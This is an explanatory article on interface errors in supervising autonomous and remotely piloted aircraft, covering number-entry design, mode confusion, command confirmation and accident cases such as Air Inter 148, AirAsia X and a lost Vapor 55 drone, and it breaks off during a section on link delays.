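# Interface errors in supervising autonomous aircraft: entering values, confirming commands and enforcing procedures

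## How a person supervises an aircraft that flies itself

An autonomous aircraft's onboard computers hold its height and heading, follow a route and, in newer designs, taxi, take off and land. A human supervisor decides where the aircraft should go, sends it commands and watches for trouble, but does not steer it from moment to moment. A supervisor who is not aboard works at a control station, which has screens, keyboards, levers and buttons and may be beside the runway or overseas. A radio or satellite connection, called the command link, carries commands to the aircraft and status reports back.

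Supervising an aircraft instead of flying it by hand changes which errors matter. A pilot flying by hand feels almost at once when the aircraft goes the wrong way, but a supervisor types a number, presses a button and reads the result off a display, and may learn only minutes later that the aircraft received 500 feet instead of 5,000, or never received the command. Such errors depend heavily on the design of the controls and displays, which is why they are called interface errors. Aviation's usual defences against them, such as reading an instruction back aloud or working through a checklist, come from cockpits with a pilot on board.

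US federal rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight however much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 conference that under these rules a remote pilot, the person in charge at the control station, can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. According to Aerospace America (2026), she also argued that people are bad at the job this leaves them, which is to watch for rare failures and then step in fast. She recommended human-autonomy teaming, in which the machine reports what it is doing and signals that it needs help as it nears its limits.

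### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

Cargo aircraft are the clearest example of supervision from a distance. In July 2025, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small utility aircraft converted by Joby Aviation, flew daily around the Hawaiian islands while its operators sat at a ground station in Guam, thousands of miles away. The aircraft can taxi, take off, land and take a new flight plan in mid-mission, according to *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (Clouse, 2025). A safety pilot was aboard every flight but never needed to touch the controls. In September 2026, *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reported a 3,199-mile crossing of the United States, again without a control input from the safety pilot.

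In November 2023 Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a Caravan from Hollister for 12 minutes with nobody aboard, while a remote pilot about 50 miles away made the radio calls and monitored progress (Transport Topics, *Pilotless FedEx, Reliable Robotics Plane Completes Flight*). The pilot could not look out of the window for other traffic. In a later test, NASA and the company partly made up for this by sending the remote pilot data from a ground radar. By October 2026 Reliable was demonstrating autonomous taxi, takeoff and landing at Albuquerque's main airport under a federal programme, according to Daleo (2026), *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*.

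The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them, the YFQ-42A, flew its first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026. According to its maker, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), autonomy mode was switched on at the ground station console, and an autonomy operator on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. GA-ASI (2026) reported that the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy". The flight shows that a person can command the aircraft this way, but the error rate is unknown because GA-ASI did not report how many commands were refused, repeated or mistyped.

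The supervisor may also be flying another aircraft. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that in early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of a YFQ-44A, a rival drone from Anduril, for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) described the pilot's commands as "high-level directives". In a 2025 demonstration with an older General Atomics drone, the F-22 pilot had used a tablet in the cockpit. A pilot in a cockpit has far less attention to spare for a screen than a supervisor in a quiet room in Guam. The stakes of a command are also rising. On 1 December 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired a missile at a digital target.

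### Who does what

Job titles differ between programmes, and flight tests use more people than routine service is likely to. Three works describe the division of labour in enough detail to compare. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) charts the crew for tests of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that machine-learning software first flew in July 2023. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for hazards in the commands and feedback passing between people and machines. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to a hypothetical test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of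 tests of a Quad City Challenger 2, a two-seat aeroplane that the company Ribbit automated so that it can fly with or without a pilot aboard.

| Role | Can command | Can see or hear | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | By voice: start the next test point, abort, begin recovery, avoid weather or traffic | Data sent down from the aircraft; the crew's voices | Bowers and Thomas; Hobbs and colleagues |
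| Remote pilot | Fly the aircraft, begin recovery, switch autonomy mode on or off | Aircraft status, whether autonomy mode is on, the reason for an automatic shut-off | Bowers and Thomas |
| Autonomy operator | Load the software's task, disable the software | The software's status and commands, whether it is in control | Bowers and Thomas |
| Onboard safety pilot | Engage or disengage the autopilot, fly by hand | Flight displays, the view outside, the motion of the aircraft | Wang and colleagues; Hobbs and colleagues |

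More people can stop a test than can steer the aircraft. The ground station, the pilot of the lead aircraft and the crew of the test aircraft could each call a halt to a Have Leash test. The test aircraft's safety pilot had the final say on safety of flight and was supposed to keep the lead aircraft in sight at all times. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* that a Dutch team flying a scale model of an Airbus A320 built a control station for four people, but only one position has the primary flight controls. If one of the other three notices that the model needs steering, they must first tell the person at that position.

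An onboard safety pilot can reach the controls most directly. Wang and colleagues report that during takeoff the test pilot's hand hovered over the autopilot disengage switch, then moved away once the perceived risk fell. The study's trust figures are weak evidence because two pilots and three engineers reconstructed them afterwards from recordings, but the hand's position needs little interpretation. Crew members aboard also felt acceleration and vibration that made them wary. A remote pilot doesn't get these cues unless a display provides them.

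When several people share the work, a command takes more steps to reach the aircraft. On the XQ-58A chart, the test conductor calls for the next test point by voice, the autonomy operator loads the task and the remote pilot enables autonomy mode. Because the call is spoken, a misheard word can do as much harm as a mistyped digit. The YFQ-42A flight split the work similarly between the console and the autonomy operator.

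### Slips, mistakes and Norman's two gaps

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, as when a supervisor means to enter an altitude of 5,000 feet and types 500. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, often because the person misunderstands the situation. A supervisor who believes that a 6,000-foot ridge ahead is only 4,000 feet high may order 5,000 feet and type it correctly. Checking the screen can catch the slip but not the mistake, because the mistaken altitude is the one the supervisor meant to enter.

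A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of the system but is taken in another. In the 2006 crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, for instance, a lever that had been adjusting a camera began controlling the engine's fuel when the crew changed consoles.

Designers use the word "affordance" to discuss what invites such errors. The psychologist James Gibson coined it in the 1970s for what the world lets a person or animal do, whether or not anybody notices the possibility. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought it into design, where people also use it for what a control's appearance suggests. What a control allows can differ from what it appears to allow. An altitude box may accept five digits when its designer intended three, and a flat label on a touchscreen may look like a button but do nothing.

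Norman described the use of any device as a cycle of execution and evaluation. According to Michigan Tech's *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a person executes by turning a goal into an intention and then into specific actions, and evaluates by working out what happened. A gap, or gulf, can open in either half of the cycle. *User Experience Design*, a set of university lecture slides (Hansberry, 2023), gives Norman's definitions of both gulfs. The gulf of execution is the difference between what users intend and what the system lets them do, or how well it supports them in doing it. The gulf of evaluation concerns whether the system presents its state in a form that users can perceive directly and interpret against what they expected.

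The first gap appears when a supervisor wants the aircraft "above that cloud" but can only enter a number. The second appears when the supervisor has pressed "send" but the altitude still reads 3,000 feet, and the supervisor cannot tell whether the command was lost, the aircraft refused it, or the climb has not started yet.

Norman titled the chapter on error in *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* (2013) "Human Error? No, Bad Design". Design is the right place to look first for the cause of slips and mode errors, but the title goes too far when applied to mistakes, because a person can misjudge a ridge even at an excellent console.

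### One command from intention to confirmation

Suppose a remote pilot has to make an aircraft climb from 3,000 to 5,000 feet. The command passes through six steps and can fail at any of them.

A command to climb begins as an intention. An air traffic controller may have asked for the climb, since remote pilots talk to controllers by voice as other pilots do, or the pilot may have seen weather or high ground ahead. The pilot can form the wrong intention by mishearing the controller or by relying on a wrong display. McCafferty and Bumgardner give a case from the Dutch model aircraft in which the displayed airspeed is false or missing, so the operator doesn't realise how slowly the aircraft is flying and retracts the flaps, which risks loss of control. If the intention is wrong, the result can be wrong even when every later step works perfectly.

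The next step is entry, in which the pilot selects the aircraft, if the station controls more than one, finds the altitude field, types the number and presses a button. Most slips and mode errors happen or become visible at this step. For example, the pilot may leave out a digit, overlook that the field is in hundreds of feet, or still have another aircraft selected. Even a small aircraft can be confusing to control. The Dutch team analysed 33 separate control actions for its model, from stick and throttle inputs to flap settings and autopilot modes.

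The command link then has to carry the message. Hobbs and colleagues list data dropout as a possible cause of four of their six hazards, including loss of safe separation from other aircraft or terrain and departure from the permitted airspace. Reliable Robotics and NASA have planned tests of what the aircraft should do when the link fails, according to AOPA's *Flying the pattern with robot 208B*. Reliable's link also lets the receiver verify cryptographically that the data is original and unaltered, according to I-Connect007's *Reliable Robotics Remotely Pilots Aircraft from Private Control Center*. This protects the message from corruption and forgery, but it doesn't detect a wrong value the pilot typed.

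When a command reaches the aircraft, the software may accept it, refuse it or change it. Reliable told NBAA, the business aviation association, that its system refuses any flight plan that would take the aircraft into terrain. Such a check blocks an altitude with a missing digit in the mountains, but it would accept 500 feet over a coastal plain because that altitude clears the ground.

Changed commands are harder to notice than refused ones. General Atomics president David Alexander told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the YFQ-42A's autopilot limits commands and scales them with speed to protect the aircraft. In Have Leash, a software filter would replace any control signal from the neural network that broke a safety limit with the nearest signal that did not. Both protections are sensible, but the aircraft may do something close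 to what somebody asked for, with no refusal to draw attention to the difference.

Execution is the climb itself. The climb may start late or stop early, a collision-avoidance function may interrupt it, or the autopilot may make an error even when the command is correct. The YFQ-42A crash shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026 counts as an execution failure rather than an operator entry error, because GA-ASI's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Alexander told Trimble that this autopilot was a new design that had made only about 43 flights.

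Last, the supervisor has to find out what happened to the command. A single green light cannot show whether the aircraft has received the command, accepted it, started carrying it out or completed it. A box that reads 5,000 after the pilot presses the button may show only what the pilot typed. Confirmation has to come from the aircraft, in a form that a busy person will notice.

Even a message from the aircraft can mislead the operator. Bowers and Thomas analyze a hypothetical scenario in which a drone like the Navy's X-47B is due to land with little fuel left. The drone confirms the landing without accounting for crosswind. Its software then estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways drift at altitude, calculates that it is too strong and abandons the approach without warning. The remote operator, who has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, still expects a landing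 and so delays the override that would force one. Requesting the landing again leads to another abort while the fuel runs down.

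## Entering numbers: digit counts, units and misread values

A supervisor who wants an aircraft at 5,000 feet types four digits, which software has to turn into an altitude. When the operator presses Enter, or when the field is full, the software matches the text against a pattern such as three digits or five. It then multiplies the number by the field's assumed unit, checks that the result is within the permitted range and, if it is, replaces the old target with the new one. Programmers often don't notice that they are deciding what happens to text that doesn't fit the pattern. *Interactive numerals* (2017), a study of numbers that a computer interprets while a person is still typing them, traces programmers' mistakes mostly to an unconscious assumption that number input is trivial.

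### What happens to "90"

Suppose an aircraft is flying west, on a heading of 270 degrees, and the operator wants to turn it east, which pilots write as 090. If the operator types 90 into a field that expects three digits, the result depends on how the software was designed to handle a two-digit entry, which the screen doesn't show.

| What the field does with "90" | Heading in force | What the aircraft does |
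|---|---|---|
| Adds a zero on the left | 090 | Turns east, as intended |
| Adds a zero on the right | 900, which is not a heading | Depends on the next rule: keeps flying west if the software refuses 900, turns north if it cuts 900 to 360, turns south if it subtracts two full circles and gets 180 |
| Rejects the entry | 270 | Keeps flying west, which does little harm if the operator sees the rejection |
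| Waits for a third digit | 270, with "90" on the screen | Keeps flying west |

Waiting for a third digit is the most misleading of these designs because the screen shows the number the operator wanted, so the entry looks correct when the operator checks it. But the field is still open, and if the operator then types a speed of 120 knots, the 1 may go into the heading field and make it 901.

An altitude field has the same problem, and units make it worse. If the field expects five digits in feet and the operator types 5000, padding on the left gives the correct 05000, but padding on the right gives 50,000 feet. A sensible limit would reject 50,000 feet for a small cargo aircraft, but not for a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone that cruises at around 60,000 feet.

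Suppose the field counts hundreds of feet, so that the right entry for 5,000 feet is 050. An operator who types 5000 has asked for 500,000 feet, which any range check should reject. But a three-digit field may drop a digit before the check. If it keeps the first three, it holds 500, meaning 50,000 feet, and if it keeps the last three, it holds 000. The opposite mistake is harder to notice and more dangerous near the ground. An operator used to hundreds types 50 into a field that counts single feet, and orders the aircraft down to 50 feet.

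### How a field produces the wrong value

Requiring a fixed number of digits can protect the operator. If an altitude field accepts only five-digit entries, an operator who drops a digit gets an error message instead of sending the aircraft into a descent. This protection is lost if the field also adds leading zeros to short entries. An operator who types 500 instead of 5,000 then sees 00500, a complete five-digit altitude with no gap to reveal the mistake.

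Designers leave units off labels because they assume everybody knows them, but pilots use two units for height on an ordinary flight. In Australia, for example, they use feet up to 10,000 feet and flight levels above that. A flight level is in hundreds of feet, so 28,000 feet is flight level 280. A supervisor who moves between two control stations may find that a field labelled "ALT" is in feet at one and in hundreds of feet at the other.

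Rounding 5,050 feet to 5,100 may do no harm, but clipping a typed value to the nearest permitted one, as the Have Leash filter would do with control signals, can hide a mistake. If the limit is 25,000 feet and the operator enters 50,000 by mistake, the aircraft goes to 25,000 feet, an altitude that nobody requested but that looks normal on the display.

Values already in a field can also cause errors. If the field still holds 3000 when the operator starts typing, the new digits may replace the old ones or join them. An operator who stops to answer the radio may also return to a filled-in field and assume the entry is finished, although the number is from the previous leg of the flight. A manufacturer's default has the same effect because it fills the field with a value no operator entered.

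Using one window for two quantities saves space on a crowded panel, but it lets the operator enter a value in the wrong mode. When the operator dials 33, a mode selector elsewhere determines whether the software treats it as a rate of descent or an angle. Digits that are right for one are badly wrong for the other, and dialling them carefully doesn't prevent the error.

### Experiments on typed numbers

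Much of the research on number entry concerns medical devices. A nurse programming a drug pump has much the same task as a supervisor entering an altitude, and a dose wrong by a factor of ten can kill the patient. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, defined the "out by 10" error, which a person makes by miskeying a decimal point or a zero. They found that very few systems try to detect or block errors in typed numbers, and that some ignore an error and process the rest of the input arbitrarily. They calculated that, under what they call reasonable assumptions, better design could halve the probability of out-by-10 errors, but this is a prediction rather than a measured reduction. They also built a demonstration interface to show that the approach was practical.

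Software can't determine which number a person has in mind, so the easiest errors to block are malformed entries, such as those with two decimal points or one digit too many. Blocking them is useful because a malformed entry is often the only sign that a finger slipped. Some numbers also have a built-in test that can reveal mistakes. *Interactive numerals* discusses the case of Fossbakk, in which a computer failed to catch a detectable mistake in a bank account number. Altitudes and headings have no such test. The same study points out that a calculator can't determine what sort of number the user intends.

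The style of entry matters as well as the error handling. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared the two main styles on medical devices, which are serial entry on a 12-key keypad like a telephone's and incremental entry, in which a knob or a pair of keys moves the number up and down. The experimenters introduced errors into numbers that people had already entered, to test whether they noticed. People using the incremental controls noticed more of the errors, spent longer looking at the display and entered numbers more accurately.

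This is probably because a person can type on a keypad without looking at the result, but has to watch the number change to turn a knob to 5,000. Keypad errors can also be much larger. One extra keystroke turns 5,000 into 50,000, while one extra click on a knob that moves in hundreds gives 5,100. Based on the size of the errors they saw, the experimenters suggested that incremental entry could reduce deaths compared with the keypad. But incremental entry takes longer, and a supervisor avoiding other traffic may not have the time. A small error may also be harder to spot than an absurd one.

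Later work from this field measured the errors that people miss. *Unreliable numbers* (2015) reports that about 3.5% of numbers entered on conventional numeric keyboards were wrong and unnoticed, and *Interactive numerals* reports nearly 4%. The rate at a control station is probably different, because laboratory volunteers have less at stake than a remote pilot and usually have no colleague checking them. If it were 3.5%, an operator who typed 20 values in a flight would have about an even chance of leaving at least one of them wrong. Because the figure counts only mistakes that people failed to notice themselves, it is far too high for any design that relies on the operator to catch them.

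Researchers have also tried to compare designs without waiting for volunteers to make mistakes. In *Safer "5-key" number entry user interfaces using differential formal analysis*, Cauchi, Gimblett and colleagues (2012) used simulated users. At least two analysts list the features that a designer can vary, then run keystroke sequences containing slips through every combination of those features. A manufacturer could test an altitude field this way before anybody flies with it. In *Employing Number-Based Graphical Representations to Enhance the Effects of Visual Check*, Tu, Oladimeji and colleagues (2015) paired numbers with graphics to help people see a wrong number. Designers have been slow to adopt much of this research. Oladimeji, Thimbleby and colleagues write in *Issues in number entry user interface styles* that designers do not understand the intricacies of the different styles well,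 and Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2013) write in *A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces* that until recently research had mostly looked at the keypad alone.

### Wrong values in uncrewed aircraft

Few accident reports on uncrewed aircraft describe a person typing a wrong number, but that doesn't show the error is rare. Reviews of US military drone accidents up to the early 2000s sorted human-factors cases into categories such as landing error, display design and procedural error. A mistyped value could be recorded under either of the last two and never counted separately.

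The clearest case is the loss of a 25-kilogram helicopter, a Vapor 55, in September 2016. It was making a test flight from a beach at Ballina, on Australia's east coast, when it lost its data link and headed for its programmed "home" position. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), that position was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north. The helicopter could fly for an hour at most, and searchers never found it. ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) traced the error to one incorrect latitude.

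The pilot had loaded a picture of the beach into the control station and set its location by entering the coordinates of two points on it, one in the north-west and one in the south-east. The pilot entered the latitude of the south-eastern point as north instead of south. The station defaulted to north, and according to the operator the flight manual didn't mention this. The pilot then placed the home position and the waypoints by dragging icons onto the picture, so the error affected all their coordinates.

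The arithmetic explains the odd destination. If the digits were right and only the hemisphere was wrong, the software placed the ends of the beach at about 28.8 degrees south and 28.8 degrees north, some 6,400 kilometres apart. An icon one-fifth of the way from the first point to the second would then lie at about 17 degrees south, close to the home position of 17.2 degrees south in the recorded data. Icons more than halfway across would fall north of the equator, as four of the waypoints did.

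The pilot reported that both the pilot and an observer had checked the latitude and longitude of every waypoint before the flight. The station also had a page showing the total distance of the planned flight, which could have exposed the error at once, but the operator's pre-flight procedure didn't include checking it. The manufacturer argued against changing the default to south, saying this could interfere with proper pre-flight checks. A field with no default would have avoided that dispute and required one more keystroke from the pilot.

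Nobody appears to have typed the wrong speed that caused a Global Hawk's taxi accident, though the accident often comes up in discussions of wrong values. On 6 December 1999 the drone returned early to Edwards Air Force Base in California because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. It landed safely and stopped. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots (about 290 kilometres an hour), failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported the Air Force's statement that the aircraft had been "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at that speed, and put the damage at $5.3 million.

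The commanded speed of 155 knots came from planning software, not from a person at a keyboard. *Air Force: Software Glitch Caused Global Hawk UAV Mishap* (Liang, 2000) reported that the accident board blamed software. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) explains that the software set this speed, meant for descents, between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a set amount. Its developers hadn't foreseen that two points on a taxi route could differ by that much, so the software applied the rule on the ground, and the crew didn't know.

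*Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the programme, reports instead that air traffic congestion had forced the aircraft onto a secondary contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. Those commands made the aircraft accelerate and turn right as it would after takeoff. The two accounts disagree about the plan's purpose, but they could both describe the same failure, in which software wrote a bad number and no one checked it. The study adds that staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time, and that a mission could have hundreds of waypoints. Tired people are poor at finding one absurd speed in such a list, but a simple comparison with a taxi-speed limit would have found it.

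### Three airliner cases

Airliners have better records of wrongly entered values because they carry flight recorders and official investigators examine their accidents in detail. The pilots were aboard, so the consequences differed from those at a remote station, but entering a number was much the same.

Air Inter flight 148 is the best-known case of one window displaying two quantities. The Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The captain had only 162 hours on the type and the co-pilot 61. On the A320's autopilot panel, the crew could set a descent as either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and both appeared in the same window. The window showed 33 for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute and 3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees.

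RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an account by a German research group, puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. A 3.3-degree slope loses about 350 feet per nautical mile, so two miles further on the aircraft would have been at 4,300 feet, where RVS says it should have been. It had instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute rather than about 800, and it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet.

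The rate of descent is established, but its explanation is a strong inference from the match between the two numbers. The investigators considered that the crew might have set the wrong value or confused the modes, either by forgetting to change modes or by failing to complete the change. FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, also lists a fault in the control panel, which the investigators rated very improbable. RVS notes that they did not definitively establish how the rate came about.

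They were firmer about the design. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes their view that the layout of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed even if a panel fault was possible. The Commission of Investigation records that within a month of the crash French authorities had warned airlines about the risk of confusing the modes and asked them to check their crew procedures. In the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the commission asked Airbus to make the panel show the number unambiguously, in the units pilots normally use, and to show the target on the main flight display as well, where pilots were supposed to check the result of their commands. It wrote that the symbols already on that display did not offer the best chance of detecting a confusion.

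A missing digit caused the second case, and the evidence for it is much better. On 10 March 2015, the captain of an AirAsia X Airbus A330 at Sydney was entering the aircraft's position into the navigation system. He copied the coordinates, a string of 16 characters, from a sign at the gate. The longitude was 151 degrees 9.8 minutes east, which a pilot types as 15109.8. ATSB's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016) established from flight data that the 0 was missing, which left 1519.8. The system held this as 01519.8, or 15 degrees 19.8 minutes east, a valid longitude near Cape Town, about 11,000 kilometres away.

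The wrong position caused the pilots' instruments to show the wrong heading. The system calculates the aircraft's heading relative to true north, then corrects for the difference between true and magnetic north at the aircraft's position. The correction for the wrong position differed from Sydney's by 36 degrees. After takeoff the aircraft turned left onto a heading of 132 degrees while the main displays read 170, and it crossed the departure path of the parallel runway, where a controller was holding another aircraft. The crew then made things worse by switching off two of the three navigation units while trying to reset them. With the weather worsening at Sydney, they flew to Melbourne, following a controller's directions.

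The ATSB explained why several checks before takeoff failed to catch the error. The system had probably displayed a second prompt to realign, which signals a large change of position. This prompt looked much like the routine one that appears on nearly every flight, and the captain believed some aircraft needed the step twice. The first officer checked the entries but didn't expect an error, having rarely found any there. The crew compared the planned distance with the paper flight plan, but the computer calculated that distance from the route, not the aircraft's position, so it was correct despite the position error. The three navigation units agreed because all three had started from the same wrong longitude.

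The satellite receivers had the true position, but when it differed greatly from the navigation units' position, the system discarded it and kept the one that depended on the captain's typing. Since 2013, Airbus had offered an optional upgrade that set the starting position automatically from satellite data and rejected any typed position that disagreed, but this aircraft didn't have the upgrade. Airbus also recommended adjusting the position with up and down keys instead of typing it, which is the incremental method that did better in the laboratory.

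The ATSB cites error rates of 3% for entering seven-digit numbers into a telephone and 1% for a routine task that calls for care. Reported position-entry errors in the affected fleet appear to be much rarer. About 280 of the 515 affected aircraft still lacked the upgrade in 2016, and Airbus's records suggested about two position-entry occurrences a year. If each aircraft needed one entry a day, there was roughly one reported occurrence in 50,000 entries. Pilots catch most slips themselves or through a colleague's check, and some errors are too small to matter or are never reported. Even so, the comparison suggests that ordinary checking works very well most of the time, and that errors get through when several checks miss them for the same reason.

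On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 with 257 passengers, was leaving Melbourne on a 14-hour flight to Dubai. The first officer typed the aircraft's weight into a laptop that calculates take-off settings, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Typo Officially Confirmed To Have Caused Airliner Tail-Strike on Takeoff*. The weight entered was plausible but wrong, 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, so the software gave settings that were far too low. The aircraft struck its tail and overran the runway, according to the official report, ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun*. The captain called for full thrust and the aircraft climbed away. Ballard (2021), an ATSB investigator, notes that the crew found the wrong weight only later, while preparing to land.

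The ATSB established that the wrong weight was entered into the laptop and led to the wrong settings. Why four pilots missed the error is a matter of judgement. According to the investigators' findings, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, these crews flew more than one aircraft type and weights varied widely between flights, so they had a poor sense of what a reasonable figure looked like. A later check used "green dot" speed, a reference speed that depends on weight. The paperwork had no set place for this speed, so crews recorded it informally, which made the check somewhat less effective.

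### Range checks, labels and previews

A range check is the simplest remedy, but it misses nearly all of these errors. Fifteen degrees east is a valid longitude, 262.9 tonnes is a valid weight for a lightly loaded A340, and an airliner can descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The check works better when the limits depend on what the aircraft is doing. For example, a taxiing limit would have rejected the speed of 155 knots, which a flight limit would have allowed.

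Limits on single values also fail to prevent dangerous combinations, as Bowers and Thomas found in the XQ-58A. The aircraft clips each of its neural network's commands to a minimum and maximum. Because the clipping does not depend on earlier commands, the software could set up a growing oscillation with every command inside its limits. Limits on typed values have the same weakness, since an altitude of 500 feet and a heading of 090 may each be acceptable but together could fly the aircraft into a hill to the east.

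Comparing an entry with independent data catches much more. A check against satellite position would have caught the AirAsia X longitude error, and a check against the aircraft's loading documents would have caught the Emirates weight error. The comparison needs a source that doesn't share the error and a rule for which value to use when the two disagree. It must also rarely interrupt operators, because if they have to confirm every unusual altitude, they will learn to press "confirm" as automatically as the A330 crews responded to their alignment prompt.

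An interface that shows the interpreted value displays "climb to 5,000 ft" instead of the "050" the operator typed. Showing the change from the present altitude also helps, because "descend 2,500 ft" would startle an operator who wanted to climb. This works well against padding, clipping and hidden units, but it helps little when the operator doesn't know the right number, as most people wouldn't for the longitude of Sydney.

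A preview draws the path the aircraft would follow. A wrong waypoint is obvious on a map seen from above, but a wrong altitude needs a side view. The map must also be unaffected by the error. On the Vapor 55's control station, the waypoints appeared exactly where the pilot wanted them on the picture of the beach because the picture was off by the same amount. On the A330, one display mode would have shown the aircraft with no airport around it, but the captain had selected another, which shows the airport and the planned route without the aircraft's position. The ATSB noted that this mode can look much like a normal display.

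The table applies the remedies to the cases on paper, since none of the investigators tested them on these flights.

| Wrong value | Range check | Comparison with other data | Value shown with its unit | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft for 5,000 ft, over a coastal plain | Misses | Catches if the software has the controller's instruction; a terrain check misses | Catches if the operator reads it | Side view catches, map misses |
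| 3,300 ft/min for 3.3° (Air Inter) | Misses | Catches against terrain or the published approach | Catches if the pilot reads it | Side view catches, map misses |
| Longitude 15° for 151° (AirAsia X) | Misses | Catches against satellite position | Probably misses | Catches if the map shows the aircraft's position |
| 262.9 for 362.9 tonnes (Emirates) | Misses | Catches against loading documents | Probably misses | No flight path to draw |
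| Latitude north for south (Vapor 55) | Misses | Catches against start position or total distance | Catches if "north" stands out | Misses on the same picture |
| 155 knots while taxiing (Global Hawk) | Catches if the limit is for taxiing | Catches against the speed the turn allows | Catches if the crew sees it before the command | Misses unless it shows speed |

The hardest error to catch is a plausible wrong number. If a controller assigns 4,500 feet and the supervisor types 5,400, the value is legal, clears the terrain and produces a sensible path on any preview. Only the controller's instruction shows that the value is wrong. That instruction is usually spoken rather than sent as data, so catching the error depends on a person repeating the value aloud for somebody else to check. Sending the number to the control station as data would prevent the slip by removing the typing, as Airbus's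 upgrade did for position. The software would then need its own checks, because a computer can also supply a wrong value, as it did with the Global Hawk's 155 knots.

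## Buttons that give no clear sign the command was received

After typing the right altitude, a supervisor still has to send it and check whether the button press had any effect. The press starts a chain of software and radio messages, and a control station may show the state of the whole chain with a single light or colour change.

### Six events behind one light

Suppose an operator presses "send" on a command to climb from 3,000 to 5,000 feet. For the command to succeed, six events must occur in sequence, and the sequence can stop after any of the first five.

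| Event | What has happened | What the operator may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | The screen has registered the finger | The station has sent the command |
| Sent | The station has transmitted the message | The aircraft has the message |
| Received | The message has reached the aircraft intact | The aircraft will obey it |
| Accepted | The aircraft's software has found the command valid and will try to carry it out | The climb has begun |
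| Being carried out | The aircraft is climbing | It will reach 5,000 feet |
| Completed | The aircraft has levelled off at its target | The target is the altitude the operator meant |

A light that comes on when the operator presses the button gives the least information, but it looks the most reassuring because it responds instantly. It is also the easiest to build because it needs no data from the aircraft. *SafeSpect* (2025), a study of a headset display for inspecting buildings by drone, describes a typical single-light design, in which the autopilot button lights up while the autopilot is on. This works well if the light depends on the aircraft's own report, but a light triggered by the press comes on even when the command never leaves the station.

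"Accepted" is the hardest of these words to interpret because its meaning depends on which part of the system accepted the command. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes control software for a simulated uncrewed aircraft, the Phoenix. When the first stage of that software accepts a command, it only records it. This doesn't confirm that the software transmitted the command or that the aircraft responded, so "accepted" comes before "sent" in the table. To deal with this, the designers gave every command an identifier. A later stage links feedback to a command only if the identifiers match, the transmission was valid and the sensors have detected a result.

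### Pressing again when nothing changes

Delay makes the gaps between these events long enough for a person to notice. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command relayed through one takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the reply takes about as long. Computers at both ends add to the delay, as does the time the aircraft takes to respond.

A short-range link can perform worse than a satellite link. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), researchers used hand gestures to fly a small drone inside a university building full of wireless access points. The link carried 21.8 video frames a second without dropping while the drone was on the ground, but only 8.4 in flight in the same room, where it reconnected 48 times. Some commands timed out in the air, including an emergency stop. Latency averaged 1,766 milliseconds,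 and the software was meant to issue a command every 100 milliseconds, so about 17 more commands could come due before the drone responded to the first.

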